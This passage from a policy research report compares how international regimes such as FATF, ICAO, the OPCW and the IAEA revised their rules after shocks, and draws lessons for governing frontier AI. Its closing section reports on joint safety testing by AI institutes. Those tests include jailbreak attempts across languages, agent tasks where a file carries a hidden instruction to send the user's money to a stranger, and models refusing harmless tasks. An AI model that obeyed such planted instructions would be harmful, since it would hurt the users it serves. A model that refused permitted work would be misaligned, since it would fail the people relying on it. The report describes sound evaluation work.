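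Supporters of a central body can cite the adjustments, because a vote by the meeting of the parties can bind a government that opposed the change. Most international bodies have less power than that, and it makes the treaty centralized under the definitions used here, however few people its secretariat employs. Trade restrictions against countries outside the treaty, and the threat of them during the original negotiations, also achieved much of what persuasion alone had not.

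The regime is best described as distributed search followed by a central decision, the arrangement that did best in the example of the ten jurisdictions. The committees helped the parties learn which deadlines were feasible, and the vote let them tighten each deadline without a new round of ratification. Both had limits in the HFC dispute, where many governments and experts knew what was wrong and a central body existed, but the members disagreed about whether it should act.

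### Money laundering and crypto-assets

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The standards are not legally binding, but members of FATF and its regional bodies apply them through their own laws. Assessors from other countries then examine both the laws and how well they work. This process, which FATF calls mutual evaluation, closely resembles the peer review in experimentalist governance.

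Countries with serious weaknesses can end up on a public "grey list". They agree to an action plan and stay on the list until they have carried it out. Banks tend to treat customers from listed countries as riskier, which can make trade and investment more expensive. The list works much like a penalty default, except that it mainly hurts the country that failed to cooperate, so other members can carry out the threat without much harm to themselves.

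In October 2026, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list, which reduced the list from 22 countries to 18, according to a Taiwanese news report, 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). The four countries had been listed for two to four years, or 34 months on average. That average leaves out countries that are still listed, such as Vietnam. The deadlines for ten items in Vietnam's action plan expired in May 2025, and FATF is seriously concerned about its slow progress. The grey list gets some governments to act, but it takes years, even after FATF has told them exactly what to change.

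FATF's rules for crypto-assets show how differently the stages can proceed in a regime of this kind. FATF published a report on the risks of virtual currencies in 2014 and guidance in 2015. In March 2018, the finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, asked it to do more. FATF extended its standards to crypto-assets and the companies that trade them in October 2018, and adopted detailed requirements in June 2019. That was fifteen months after the ministers' request, which is quick compared with the ozone treaty's amendments.

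Putting it into practice was much slower. One requirement, the "Travel Rule", obliges companies to pass on the sender's and recipient's identities with each transfer. In FATF's latest survey, published in July, 83 percent of jurisdictions surveyed had passed a law implementing this rule, up from 73 percent in 2025 (FATF 2026). But almost half of the jurisdictions with a law had never taken any supervisory or enforcement action under it, according to the full report, a *Targeted Update* on virtual assets (FATF 2026). Only a little over 40 percent of those surveyed therefore had both a law and some record of enforcing it, seven years after FATF adopted the detailed rules. The share with effective enforcement is probably lower, because a single inspection counts as action.

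Coverage is better when measured by market share instead of by number of countries. FATF keeps a separate table of jurisdictions with important crypto industries, and these jurisdictions together make up about 97 percent of the global market. Compliance there would matter far more than compliance elsewhere. Yet crypto-assets move easily across borders, and criminals look for the weakest enforcement. FATF cites a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025, when the standards were already in place.

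The technology also changed after FATF wrote its rules. In decentralized finance, software carries out trades with no obvious company in charge. Of 142 jurisdictions, 44 told FATF that their safeguards cover such arrangements. Only four had required these arrangements to be licensed or registered, and two had licensed or registered any.

FATF has responded by increasing central pressure. It will review the jurisdictions with important crypto markets and publish the first results in June 2027, eight years after adopting the detailed standard. An AI network that relied on peer review and public lists could face a similar delay. Its members might agree on a test for dangerous models within about a year, then take most of a decade to build agencies that enforce it.

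### Aircraft tracking after MH370

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, has a faster legal route. Its Council, which the member governments elect, can adopt a technical standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard becomes effective after at least three months unless a majority of all member governments disapprove. In the usual cycle, experts and governments examine a proposal for a year or more, the Council adopts it in spring, and it applies from November.

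A government that cannot or will not comply may keep its own rule, but it must notify ICAO of the difference. A standard can therefore take effect before the slowest member is ready. If governments report honestly, members also learn where national practice departs from the standard. But a regime that lets every member file differences cannot guarantee that all of them will follow a standard.

On 8 March 2014, Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared with 239 people on board. At a special ICAO meeting in May, governments and the industry agreed that airlines should track their aircraft worldwide. In November 2015, 20 months after the loss, the ICAO Council required operators to track large passenger aircraft at least every 15 minutes over the oceans. The standard applied from November 2018, 36 months after the Council's decision. Those 36 months gave airlines time to install equipment and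 change procedures, and were far longer than the usual cycle requires.

Many airlines began complying long before the formal rule took effect. The satellite company Inmarsat offered them a free basic tracking service about two months after the disappearance. The dates in the rulebook therefore make the industry look slower than it was.

But regular tracking solves only part of the problem. Flight 370's normal communication systems stopped transmitting during the flight, so position reports that depended on them would have stopped too. In March 2016, the Council adopted a second standard, which requires new large aircraft to send their position automatically every minute when they are in distress. This standard fits the accident better. It was due to apply from January 2021, but ICAO postponed it to January 2025, almost eleven years after the accident.

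Adaptation time could also be measured from an earlier accident, the crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in June 2009. Searchers took nearly two years to find the wreckage on the seabed. French investigators recommended studying more frequent transmission of flight data in 2009. By this measure, the 15-minute rule took more than nine years instead of less than five. Any adaptation time depends on which warning counts as the first, and people have often ignored earlier warnings before a spectacular event.

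### Nerve agents after Salisbury

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also lists certain chemicals in "schedules", which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. The parties did not change the schedules during the treaty's first two decades.

In March 2018, attackers poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent from the Novichok family. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not include the agent. In April, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed new entries to the schedules in October.

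The treaty has a short procedure for technical changes like this one. If the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, it counts as approved and takes effect 180 days after the parties are notified. The Council recommended the Western proposal in January 2019, but Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack and which had put forward its own list, objected. The decision passed to the annual conference of all parties, which adopted both proposals in revised form in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack and about eight months later than the short procedure would have allowed.

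The treaty's tacit procedure thus did not stop the country with the strongest motive for delay from causing one. The conference still reached consensus on its first attempt, which suggests that a central forum can sometimes get even bitter opponents to agree. Russia may also have agreed because it got some of its own chemicals onto the list.

As in aviation, warnings came long before the shock. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet program, published what he said were the structures of Novichok agents in a 2008 book. In 2013, the OPCW's scientific advisers said they had too little information to comment on whether such agents existed. A network that encouraged members to share their intelligence might have helped, but those who knew most had reasons to keep quiet.

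The revision also left a gap. In August 2020, ten weeks after the new schedules took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with what the OPCW found was an unlisted nerve agent similar to the newly listed ones. Its use was still illegal because the general ban covers every toxic chemical. This supports writing AI rules that combine a broad prohibition with a detailed list the regime can update.

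### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Until the 1990s, its inspectors mainly examined the material and buildings that governments had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had been running a large hidden program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place near sites the agency regularly inspected.

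The IAEA first used the powers it already had. In February 1992, its Board of Governors confirmed that the agency could request special inspections of undeclared sites and told countries to provide design information earlier. These decisions took less than a year, but they did not ensure compliance. When the agency requested a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

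The agency began working on a broader reform in 1993. In 1995, it introduced the measures that existing agreements allowed, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites. Other measures, including wider access to locations without nuclear material, required new legal authority. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text for granting that authority, in May 1997, about six years after the discovery in Iraq.

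Each country then had to conclude its own protocol with the agency. At the end of 2024, more than 27 years later, about 140 states had one in force. Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia were among those that had not signed. Iran signed in 2003 and applied the protocol voluntarily for two periods, but never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2021. The number of states is only a rough measure of coverage, because some countries outside the protocol have little nuclear activity. A missing protocol matters most in countries that have an advanced nuclear program or a reason to want one.

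The IAEA is the most familiar model for a central AI authority, and its experience should make supporters of such an authority cautious. Although it was a permanent body with expert inspectors, it missed a major program for years. After learning from that failure, it could use its existing powers fairly quickly but could not impose new ones. A central institution therefore gains little speed if every new inspection power needs the consent of the states it would inspect.

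### The five stages compared

The table begins each case with the event that led directly to the revision, although most cases had earlier warnings. For the aviation rules, "in force" means the date they began to apply to operators.

| Case | Detected | Diagnosed | Decided | In force | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster end to CFCs | March 1988 | March 1988 | June 1990 | March 1991 | Deadlines of 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones |
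| Limits on HFCs | 2009 | 2009, but scope disputed until 2015 | October 2016 | January 2019, for those that ratified | Global use peaked in 2023; 22 parties still outside in November 2026 |
| Crypto-asset rules | 2014 | 2014–2018 | October 2018 and June 2019 | Through national laws; 83% of those surveyed had a Travel Rule law by July 2026 | Just over 40% had a law and any enforcement |
| Tracking every 15 minutes | March 2014 | May 2014 | November 2015 | November 2018 | Some airlines acted early; governments may file differences |
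| Distress tracking | March 2014 | May 2014 | March 2016 | January 2025 | New large aircraft only |
| New nerve-agent listings | March 2018 | April 2018 | November 2019 | June 2020 | Attackers used an unlisted relative in August 2020 |
| Wider nuclear inspections | 1991 | 1991–1993 | May 1997 | State by state; about 140 by the end of 2024 | Several states with nuclear programs outside |

Central decision powers helped most after a decision had been made. The nerve-agent listings took effect about six months after the vote and the CFC adjustments about eight, and both applied to every party. The HFC limits and the nuclear protocol needed each government's consent, and many years later some governments still have not accepted them. Aviation is a partial exception, because the Council had the legal power to move quickly but chose to give airlines time.

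Decisions were slow in every regime, and the fastest in the table came 20 months after the triggering event. FATF issued detailed crypto rules only 15 months after the G20's request, but by then it had known about the problem for several years. Diagnosis rarely delayed decisions once a shock had occurred. It took weeks for the nerve agent and about two months for aircraft tracking, although the Iraqi case needed a longer review. More parallel trials would probably have done little to speed up those decisions, because governments were mostly arguing about costs, powers and scope.

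### What chosen cases cannot prove

These regimes are famous partly because they revised their rules. A regime that did not act on a warning has no adoption date to put in a table, so a comparison like this one makes all kinds of regime look more adaptable than they are. If the study had ended a few years earlier, the responses to the lost Air France flight and the early disclosures about Novichok agents would have looked like failures to learn.

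The theory's own examples have a similar bias, because de Búrca and colleagues label failures separately as "pseudo-experimentalist". One of these is the International Labour Organization, where employers and trade unions could each veto reform. A fairer test would be to classify regimes by structure before anyone knew how well they did, then follow all of them after similar shocks.

The stakes in most of these cases were also lower than in AI. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some expected to sell the substitutes. Hardly any government openly wanted to keep Novichok agents legal, and airlines lose customers when aircraft disappear. Frontier AI developers and their governments stand to gain far more, both economically and militarily, so a procedure that worked for refrigerants might fail against a leading AI company. The stakes in the nuclear case are closer to those in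 AI, and there the countries that mattered most could refuse the new rules.

The technologies these regimes governed also changed more slowly than AI. CFCs did not change between 1987 and 1996, and airliners stay in service for decades. The nerve-agent revision took 27 months from the attack to entry into force. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, the AI frontier would advance about 31 points in that time, roughly 1.5 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Of the five cases, crypto-assets come closest to AI in speed of change, and they have one of the weakest compliance records.

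Finally, every case combines centralized and networked features. FATF has a central standard but relies on national laws, and the ozone treaty has expert networks but binding votes. If such a regime does well, advocates of either model can credit the features they favor. Comparisons within a regime are safer because they hold more constant. At the London meeting of 1990, the same governments used two procedures for the same environmental problem. Changes made under one took 8 months to come into force, while those made under the other took 25. But both procedures belonged to the same central body, so even this comparison can only inform the design of a central body, not show whether a network would have been faster.

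## Field studies of peer review and policy trials

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following many governments that face the same task at the same time. A few have used lotteries or experiments to rule out coincidence. Most of this work concerns the decision stage of adaptation, and it offers almost no evidence on how quickly a central body would have reached the same rules.

### Do governments copy what works?

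In 1997, the US Congress offered states money to insure children in low-income families and let each state design much of its own program. In *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006), Craig Volden compared states in pairs and recorded whether one had moved its program closer to the other's between 1998 and 2001. States were more likely to move toward a state that had reduced the share of poor children without insurance. They also tended to copy states that resembled them politically, demographically and financially.

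This is better evidence than a simple sequence of adoptions, although states that found a good design independently would also resemble the successful ones. Conditions were also unusually favorable, because every state had the same goal and could track its neighbors' progress with a single figure, the share of children still uninsured. Governments that regulate frontier AI have no comparable figure.

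Governments can also follow one another without learning anything. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) studied smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed economically with their neighbors, imitated larger cities, and responded to their state governments. The effect of imitation was the shortest-lived, and large cities imitated less than small ones, perhaps because they had staff who could evaluate a policy themselves. But Shipan and Volden measured learning by how many people in the state already lived under local restrictions, which shows that a city had the opportunity to learn but doesn't establish that it learned.

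*Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2022) covers more than 700 state policies over about seven decades. For most of that time, states were likely to adopt policies that nearby states had adopted, but since about 2000, political alignment has predicted adoption better than proximity. States may be ignoring good results from states run by the other party, or states run by the same party may want the same policies.

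In an experiment reported in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017) described other cities' zoning and foreclosure policies to American municipal officials and offered them more information. Officials ideologically opposed to a policy were less willing to learn about it, but emphasizing its success, or its adoption by their own party, could overcome their reluctance. Officials likely to favor a policy were less interested if the other party had adopted it. However, asking for information is much less risky for an official than adopting an opponent's policy, which can end a career.

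Two other studies measured officials' decisions. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told some Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, by DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, looked at 73 randomized trials of government messages in 30 American cities. The cities adopted the tested message in only 27 percent of cases, and the strength of the evidence hardly affected the decision. They were much more likely to keep a change to a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one. AI testing institutes may therefore have more success with trials that alter an existing test than with trials of separate procedures.

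### The Open Method of Coordination

The European Union relied on voluntary learning in fields where governments would not accept binding European rules. It introduced a peer review procedure for employment policy in 1997 and extended it to other fields from 2000 as the Open Method of Coordination. Governments agreed on common guidelines and indicators. One guideline asked them to offer every unemployed young person a job, training or similar help within six months. Governments then wrote national plans and examined each other's, and the EU could issue recommendations, which governments could ignore without penalty. Sabel and Zeitlin count the method as one of three routes by which the EU arrived at experimentalist governance, along with forums of regulators for privatized industries and networks of agencies.

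In 2000, EU leaders set a target of 70 percent employment among working-age people by 2010. In 2004, an expert group led by the former Dutch prime minister Wim Kok concluded that the method had "fallen far short of expectations". The employment rate reached about 66 percent in 2008 and fell to about 64 percent after the financial crisis. The missed target is poor evidence about learning, because a recession can lower employment even when policies are good, and employment might have been lower without the method.

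Casey and Gold (2005) studied peer reviews of national labor-market programs. They found that what participants learned mostly stayed within a small circle of officials and experts, and that countries seldom adopted each other's programs. Zeitlin (2005) reviewed case studies from several countries and also found few governments directly adopting what had worked abroad, but some had reconsidered their own practices after having to compare their results with others'.

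Officials also cited European recommendations to support reforms they already wanted, which makes the method's influence hard to measure. The case studies suggest that peer review without penalties can put an idea on a ministry's agenda but gives a reluctant government little reason to act on it.

### Electricity markets and the return to central rules

EU electricity regulation is a stronger case because the same participants, meeting in the Florence Forum, kept revising its rules for two decades, and the Commission could threaten them with competition cases. Among other things, they had to decide who could use the scarce power lines between countries.

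Burkhard Eberlein, who studied how grid operators recover the cost of cross-border electricity, argued in 2010 that experimentation tends to reduce the need for more of it. Once members have found a workable solution and written it into law, everyone can see who gains and who loses. Governments then need enforcement more than joint exploration, although he expected new problems to keep some experimentation going.

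Rangoni and Zeitlin (2021), in *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?*, challenged this view. They traced three regulatory problems from the late 1990s to 2019 through laws, minutes and industry papers, and interviewed 25 regulators and market participants. Their best evidence is on access to the power lines, where members settled three questions in a row.

| Question | Alternatives | What persuaded members | Binding EU law |
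|---|---|---|---|
| How should operators share out scarce capacity? | Long-term contracts and first come, first served; or auctions | Auctions on the French–Spanish border, agreed in 2000 | 2003 |
| What should they auction? | Capacity alone; or capacity and electricity together | Regional trials, especially between France, Belgium and the Netherlands, 2005–2007 | 2015 |
| How should regional auctions connect? | One calculation of flows only; or of flows and prices | A failed German–Danish trial, with agreement in 2009 | 2015 |

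The third decision is the clearest case of learning. Germany and Denmark tried to calculate only the flows jointly and leave prices to the national power exchanges. Their system twice failed to launch, and when it finally ran, the results made no economic sense. Many people had thought the approach plausible until then. Other countries then dropped it without first failing the same way themselves, which is evidence of learning rather than coincidence. The EU's agency for energy regulators estimates that the method they chose instead brings benefits of about €1 billion a year.

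The pace of this process is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to regulate AI this way. Binding law came three years after members agreed on auctions in 2000, and six years after they agreed on a common price calculation in 2009. Some regions adopted the better methods before the law required them, so the delay was shorter there.

Rangoni and Zeitlin conclude that experimentation renews itself, because each solution raised a more detailed question and the laws included scheduled reviews of their results. Between 2015 and 2017, regulators and grid operators also set up standing committees to monitor the technical codes for the whole sector. But revising the rules proved harder than scheduling reviews. The regulators' agency recommended a new framework for cross-border payments in 2013, but when Rangoni and Zeitlin wrote, the Commission had still not acted on it and no one had amended the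 technical codes.

Rangoni and Zeitlin reply that the payments, about €200 million a year, were small by the industry's standards and that the system worked reasonably well. They add that the codes were still new. Both explanations are plausible, but Eberlein's theory would also predict long periods without revision. Zeitlin helped develop experimentalist theory, and the study covers only one industry, so its findings need testing elsewhere. It also makes no comparison with a central regulator working alone.

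The evidence fits a mix of network and hierarchical governance. The forum and the regional trials produced solutions, which EU law then made binding but left open to review. In 2019, the EU strengthened the center by letting the Commission decide on certain congested grids if the governments concerned could not agree unanimously. *Balancing experimentalist and hierarchical governance in European Union electricity and telecommunications regulation* (Mathieu and Rangoni, 2019) likewise describes the two forms of governance as coexisting, to differing degrees, in both industries.

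### How often the full pattern appears

Electricity may also be unusual in how closely it follows the theory. Zeitlin's book *Extending Experimentalist Governance?* collected studies of about a dozen fields, including forestry, finance and data privacy, to see whether the EU was extending experimentalist methods beyond its borders. Rhodes reviewed the book in *Extending Experimentalist Governance* and discussed the findings of nine chapters.

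Few of the chapters found the complete pattern. Sandra Lavenex, who studied the EU's policy toward neighboring countries, called experimentalism there an "empty shell". The chapter on chemicals found some of the elements, and Elliot Posner found no experimentalism in international financial regulation. Forestry, where the EU worked with timber-exporting countries on rules against illegal logging, came closest, but even there the chapter found cooperation hard to distinguish from ordinary trade pressure. In food safety, the EU's partners had limited influence over the rules because the EU was so much more powerful.

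Rhodes concludes that such regimes appear "only rarely, and very imperfectly", even within the EU. He began as a skeptic and accuses Zeitlin of selecting the details that suit the theory, so his own review is probably somewhat selective too. The chapters are also mostly about whether such regimes exist, and a rare kind of regime could still produce excellent rules. But if these regimes seldom form even when the EU promotes them, supporters of an AI network cannot assume that regular meetings between governments will develop into one.

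### Pressure, learning and appearances

Peer review on its own is much more common. Researchers struggle to measure its effects because a government that follows a recommendation may have planned to do so anyway. Many researchers therefore ask the participants what they think.

*Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* (Carraro 2019) compares two UN procedures that differ mainly in who does the reviewing. Governments review each other's human-rights records in the Universal Periodic Review, while committees of independent experts review them in the treaty bodies. In 40 interviews and an online survey, participants thought that review by governments was particularly good at creating pressure, and that the expert committees were better at teaching and at giving an accurate picture of a country. If AI regimes work similarly, technical experts may teach a lagging government more, but other governments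 may be more likely to make it act.

Pressure and learning can also conflict. *Leaving the Doors Open or Keeping them Closed?*, by Carraro and Jongen, draws on a survey and 43 interviews about two UN reviews, one on human rights and one on corruption. Participants reported that openness increased pressure but made learning harder, presumably because officials are less willing to discuss their failures in public. The American nuclear operators' closed inspections fit this finding. An AI regime could publish its conclusions and keep the discussions private, though outsiders would then have to take the conclusions on trust.

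*Fears of Peers?* (Carraro, Conzelmann and Jongen, 2019) compared five international reviews and found that pressure varied considerably. The design of the review and how far participants accepted pressure as legitimate explained the differences, while the policy area and the organization running the review did not. A limitation of all these surveys is that people who take part in a review may overrate what it achieves.

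The UN Human Rights Council drew lots to decide when each country would come up for the Universal Periodic Review, so a government's human-rights record did not determine its date. *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt 2025) used this lottery to estimate how the reviews affected government behavior. The reviews led governments to grant more amnesties to political opponents and put more officials on trial for past abuses, but also to set up fewer truth commissions, which might have uncovered further abuses. Overall, respect for human rights neither improved nor worsened.

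Schmidt argues that governments adopt visible reforms while making future violations harder to detect. Peer review can therefore increase the number of reforms while weakening detection. An AI regime that only counted new safety policies would miss a government that had quietly stopped investigating incidents.

The WTO's Trade Policy Review Mechanism, in which members question one another's trade policies, has similarly uneven effects. Kuenzel (2019) examined whether trade between two countries grew after one raised a concern about the other's policies. Growth was more likely if the complaining country was more willing to bring formal disputes against the other, and if the concern involved manufacturing other than chemicals. Concerns did not increase agricultural trade. The result on disputes suggests that members take concerns more seriously when a penalty might follow.

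*The Trade Policy Review Mechanism at 30* (2019) found some evidence that developing countries were more willing to impose anti-dumping or anti-subsidy duties on each other in the years after a review. Its author suggests that the timing of a review may be a mild deterrent. If so, some governments were probably waiting until attention had moved elsewhere, which means the reviews affected when they acted more than what they learned. The author also complains that the reviews' findings are not widely circulated.

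Large countries also ask most of the questions. Karlas and Parízek (2018), in *Peer-reviewing in the World Trade Organization*, analyzed all 95 reviews from 2009 to 2014 and found that the EU and the United States were the most active, closely followed by China, Brazil and India. A small country with a better rule may therefore have little influence on what others learn.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs one of the strictest peer reviews. Members of its Working Group on Bribery cannot block critical reports about themselves, and the group can make them repeat an evaluation. Even so, by the OECD's count, 21 of the group's 44 member countries had never concluded a foreign-bribery case about two decades after the reviews began. Research on whether peer reviews spread good practice has found mixed results, according to *Who Reviews Whom, Where, and Why?* (2024), a study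 of the OECD's reviews of foreign aid.

Review by a central staff has its own weaknesses. Economists at the International Monetary Fund regularly assess the policies of every member country. Despite excellent access to information, they failed to warn clearly of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2011, the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office blamed groupthink among economists who shared many of the same assumptions, along with other causes. It also found that some staff felt uncomfortable challenging the largest member countries.

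### China's policy experiments

In China, local governments test policies and the central government can adopt the successful ones nationally. This arrangement looked best in the example of the ten jurisdictions. A ministry usually announces the trial and either assigns sites or invites volunteers. Local governments write their own plans, and the ministry may add more rounds before the central government decides whether to adopt the policy nationally.

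Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, searched 19,812 government documents and identified 633 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020. The experiments took an average of 2.25 years to either stop spreading or become national policy, which is quick compared with most of the treaty revisions. About 54 percent became national policy, so the center evidently rejected many policies it had considered promising.

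But the trials often gave the center biased evidence. China's main planning commission asks for representative sites, yet in 80.7 percent of the experiments the trial sites were richer on average than the places that did not take part. Wang and Yang found slightly more bias in the simpler experiments, so the need for skilled officials to run complicated policies does not seem to explain it. Bias was also greater when the center had not planned a national rollout in advance, which is when it most needed reliable evidence.

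Local governments then worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed. They spent about 5 percent more in the relevant budget area during an experiment, especially where local leaders had good prospects of promotion. Places that adopted the policy after it became national did not increase their spending in the same way.

The central government did not fully correct for these advantages. Wang and Yang show this with windfalls from land sales, which varied with local terrain and national interest rates and were unrelated to the quality of a policy. If a trial county's land revenue doubled in a year, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. The arrival of a more ambitious local leader during the trial had a similar effect. Central officials apparently credited the policy with results that came from luck and extra effort.

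After national adoption, the policies' average effect on local economic growth was 74 percent smaller outside the trial sites. Places that resembled the trial sites benefited more, so policies chosen this way tended to favor richer regions. A similar mistake in AI would be to try a testing rule with the developers that have the largest safety teams and then apply it to companies with almost no safety staff.

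In one reform, later rounds of the trial corrected the first impression. From 2003, the government let more than 1,100 counties deal with their province directly over finances instead of through a city government. The first counties were much richer than average, and richer counties benefited from the reform. Later rounds included many poorer counties, whose economies did worse after it. Wang and Yang estimate that national adoption would have helped some counties and hurt others, with no net effect. The government ended the experiment in 2015 without extending it to the whole country. Deciding after the first two years would have been faster, but most of the evidence would have come from richer counties, which were likely to benefit.

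The data leave out local trials that never gained central approval, and economic growth is a poor measure of a policy meant to improve health or the environment. Wang and Yang also do not compare the experiments with what would have happened if the central government had adopted policies without trials, so biased evidence may still be better than none. The journal version (Wang and Yang, 2025) reports the same three problems: unrepresentative sites, efforts that local officials could not repeat later, and a central government that misread the results.

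### What a coordinating center adds and distorts

A center can give local governments a reason to run trials instead of waiting for others to do so. Such waiting is a serious problem in the formal models. In China, taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22 percent increase in a local leader's probability of promotion. Leaders with stronger career incentives also wrote plans that differed more from those of earlier participants. Wang and Yang suggest that this competition may produce too many experiments. But leaders gained no comparable advantage from a failed trial, so they had an incentive to make their own look successful. The center also seldom canceled failed experiments openly, which made it harder for others to learn from them.

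Trial sites that Chinese ministries assigned directly were closer to representative than sites that volunteered, but direct assignment also allowed favoritism. When a province gained a connection to a minister who had once worked there, that minister's ministry assigned it 29 percent more experiments. A lottery like the one for the UN reviews would limit both favoritism and unrepresentative selection. More central control can also reduce experimentation. Ministries that took direct control of their local offices started significantly fewer experiments afterward.

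The studies agree most on when officials learn from trials. Officials learned from other governments when results came quickly and everyone accepted the same measure of success, as with uninsured children or a power market that failed to start. When success is harder to judge, officials can more easily choose policies by party or yield to whoever applies the most pressure. Success is harder to judge for most frontier AI rules. A center could help by setting common measures and having people with no stake in a trial evaluate it.

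Legal force probably also helps good rules spread. Binding law eventually extended the electricity solutions across the EU, while governments could ignore the lessons of the Open Method of Coordination. The comparison is suggestive at best, because an electricity market is easier to measure than a labor market and countries with connected grids cannot easily act alone.

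## What the network of AI institutes, companies and US states has learned

AI governance already has networks that operate with little binding law. Government institutes compare their test methods, companies publish and revise their own safety rules, and American states borrow from each other's laws. Each network has gone through at least one revision, so we can check how closely they follow the five steps of experimentalist governance and how long the revisions took.

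### Three joint tests of AI models

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions, and they saw it as more a gathering than an organization.

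In December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety". It describes the network's work fairly accurately, because the members' main joint activity had been comparing how they test models.

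Joint testing began in the autumn of 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same public tests. On grade-school math problems, Singapore measured 89.9 percent correct answers and the United States 96.4 percent. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's answers and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 percent (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). On a reading test, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 percent because the teams had given the model different instructions.

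This is a small but clear case of learning from peers. Singapore could hardly have noticed the problem from its own score, and the three teams solved it within weeks. It was also an easy case, because everyone agreed on what counts as a correct answer to a math problem.

The network published the first results of its second test in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes translated over 6,000 prompts to test two models in ten languages. The models' safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Another AI model graded the answers, and humans checked its grades. The institutes concluded that the AI grader was promising but still needed human oversight.

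The July 2025 test was the largest. It covered AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Nine members took part. The United States is not listed as a participant in this test or the language test, although most of the leading developers are American.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 percent. Results were only marginally better in English than in other languages,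 and not for every kind of task.

These rates compare poorly with the best results on the language test, about 99 percent, partly because a model could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to operate the tools. In English, such failures affected about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. The two AI judges disagreed with the human graders in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, mostly because the judges were too lenient.

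Britain led the part on cybersecurity, in which the British, Australian and EU teams gave two other models 119 hacking exercises and changed one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Doubling the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no additional successes. Repeated attempts mattered more, since one model solved 45 of the 79 easier exercises in some attempts and failed them in others, so a single attempt would often have been misleading. Faulty test environments also interfered with 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the models failed.

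Seah and colleagues report that raising the temperature, a setting that controls randomness in the output, hurt Model E's performance but hardly affected Model F's. *International joint testing exercise*, the web summary from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), swaps the two models. The error probably misled nobody, since the models are anonymous and the advice to tune the temperature for each model is the same either way. Anonymity probably made cooperation easier, but it also means that no regulator or customer can act on the scores.

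The institutes improved their methods from one test to the next. In the language test, human graders could see the AI judge's verdict, which might have influenced them. Five months later, in the agent test, the organizers kept the verdicts separate and used two judges instead of one. Other lessons did not carry over. The report on the language test recommends running each test several times, but the fraud tasks ran only once for each model and language.

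### From lessons to guidance

The members took much longer to write these lessons down than to learn them. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight points of agreement and five open questions they published in February 2026. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state the purpose of a test, report their methods fully enough for others to repeat it, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not agreed on how much information to share, what to prioritize when money and time are short, or how to test whole AI systems instead of the models inside them.

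The first best-practice document followed in July 2026, twenty months after the network was founded. At the trend rate, frontier AI would have gained about 23 points on Epoch AI's index in that time.

| Lesson | Joint test | First appears in network guidance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document settings, because small differences change scores | November 2024 | February 2026 | 15 months |
| Test in several languages | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
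| Check AI judges against human graders | February 2025 | July 2026 | 17 months |
| Examine an agent's steps as well as its final result | July 2025 | Not by July 2026 | More than 12 months |

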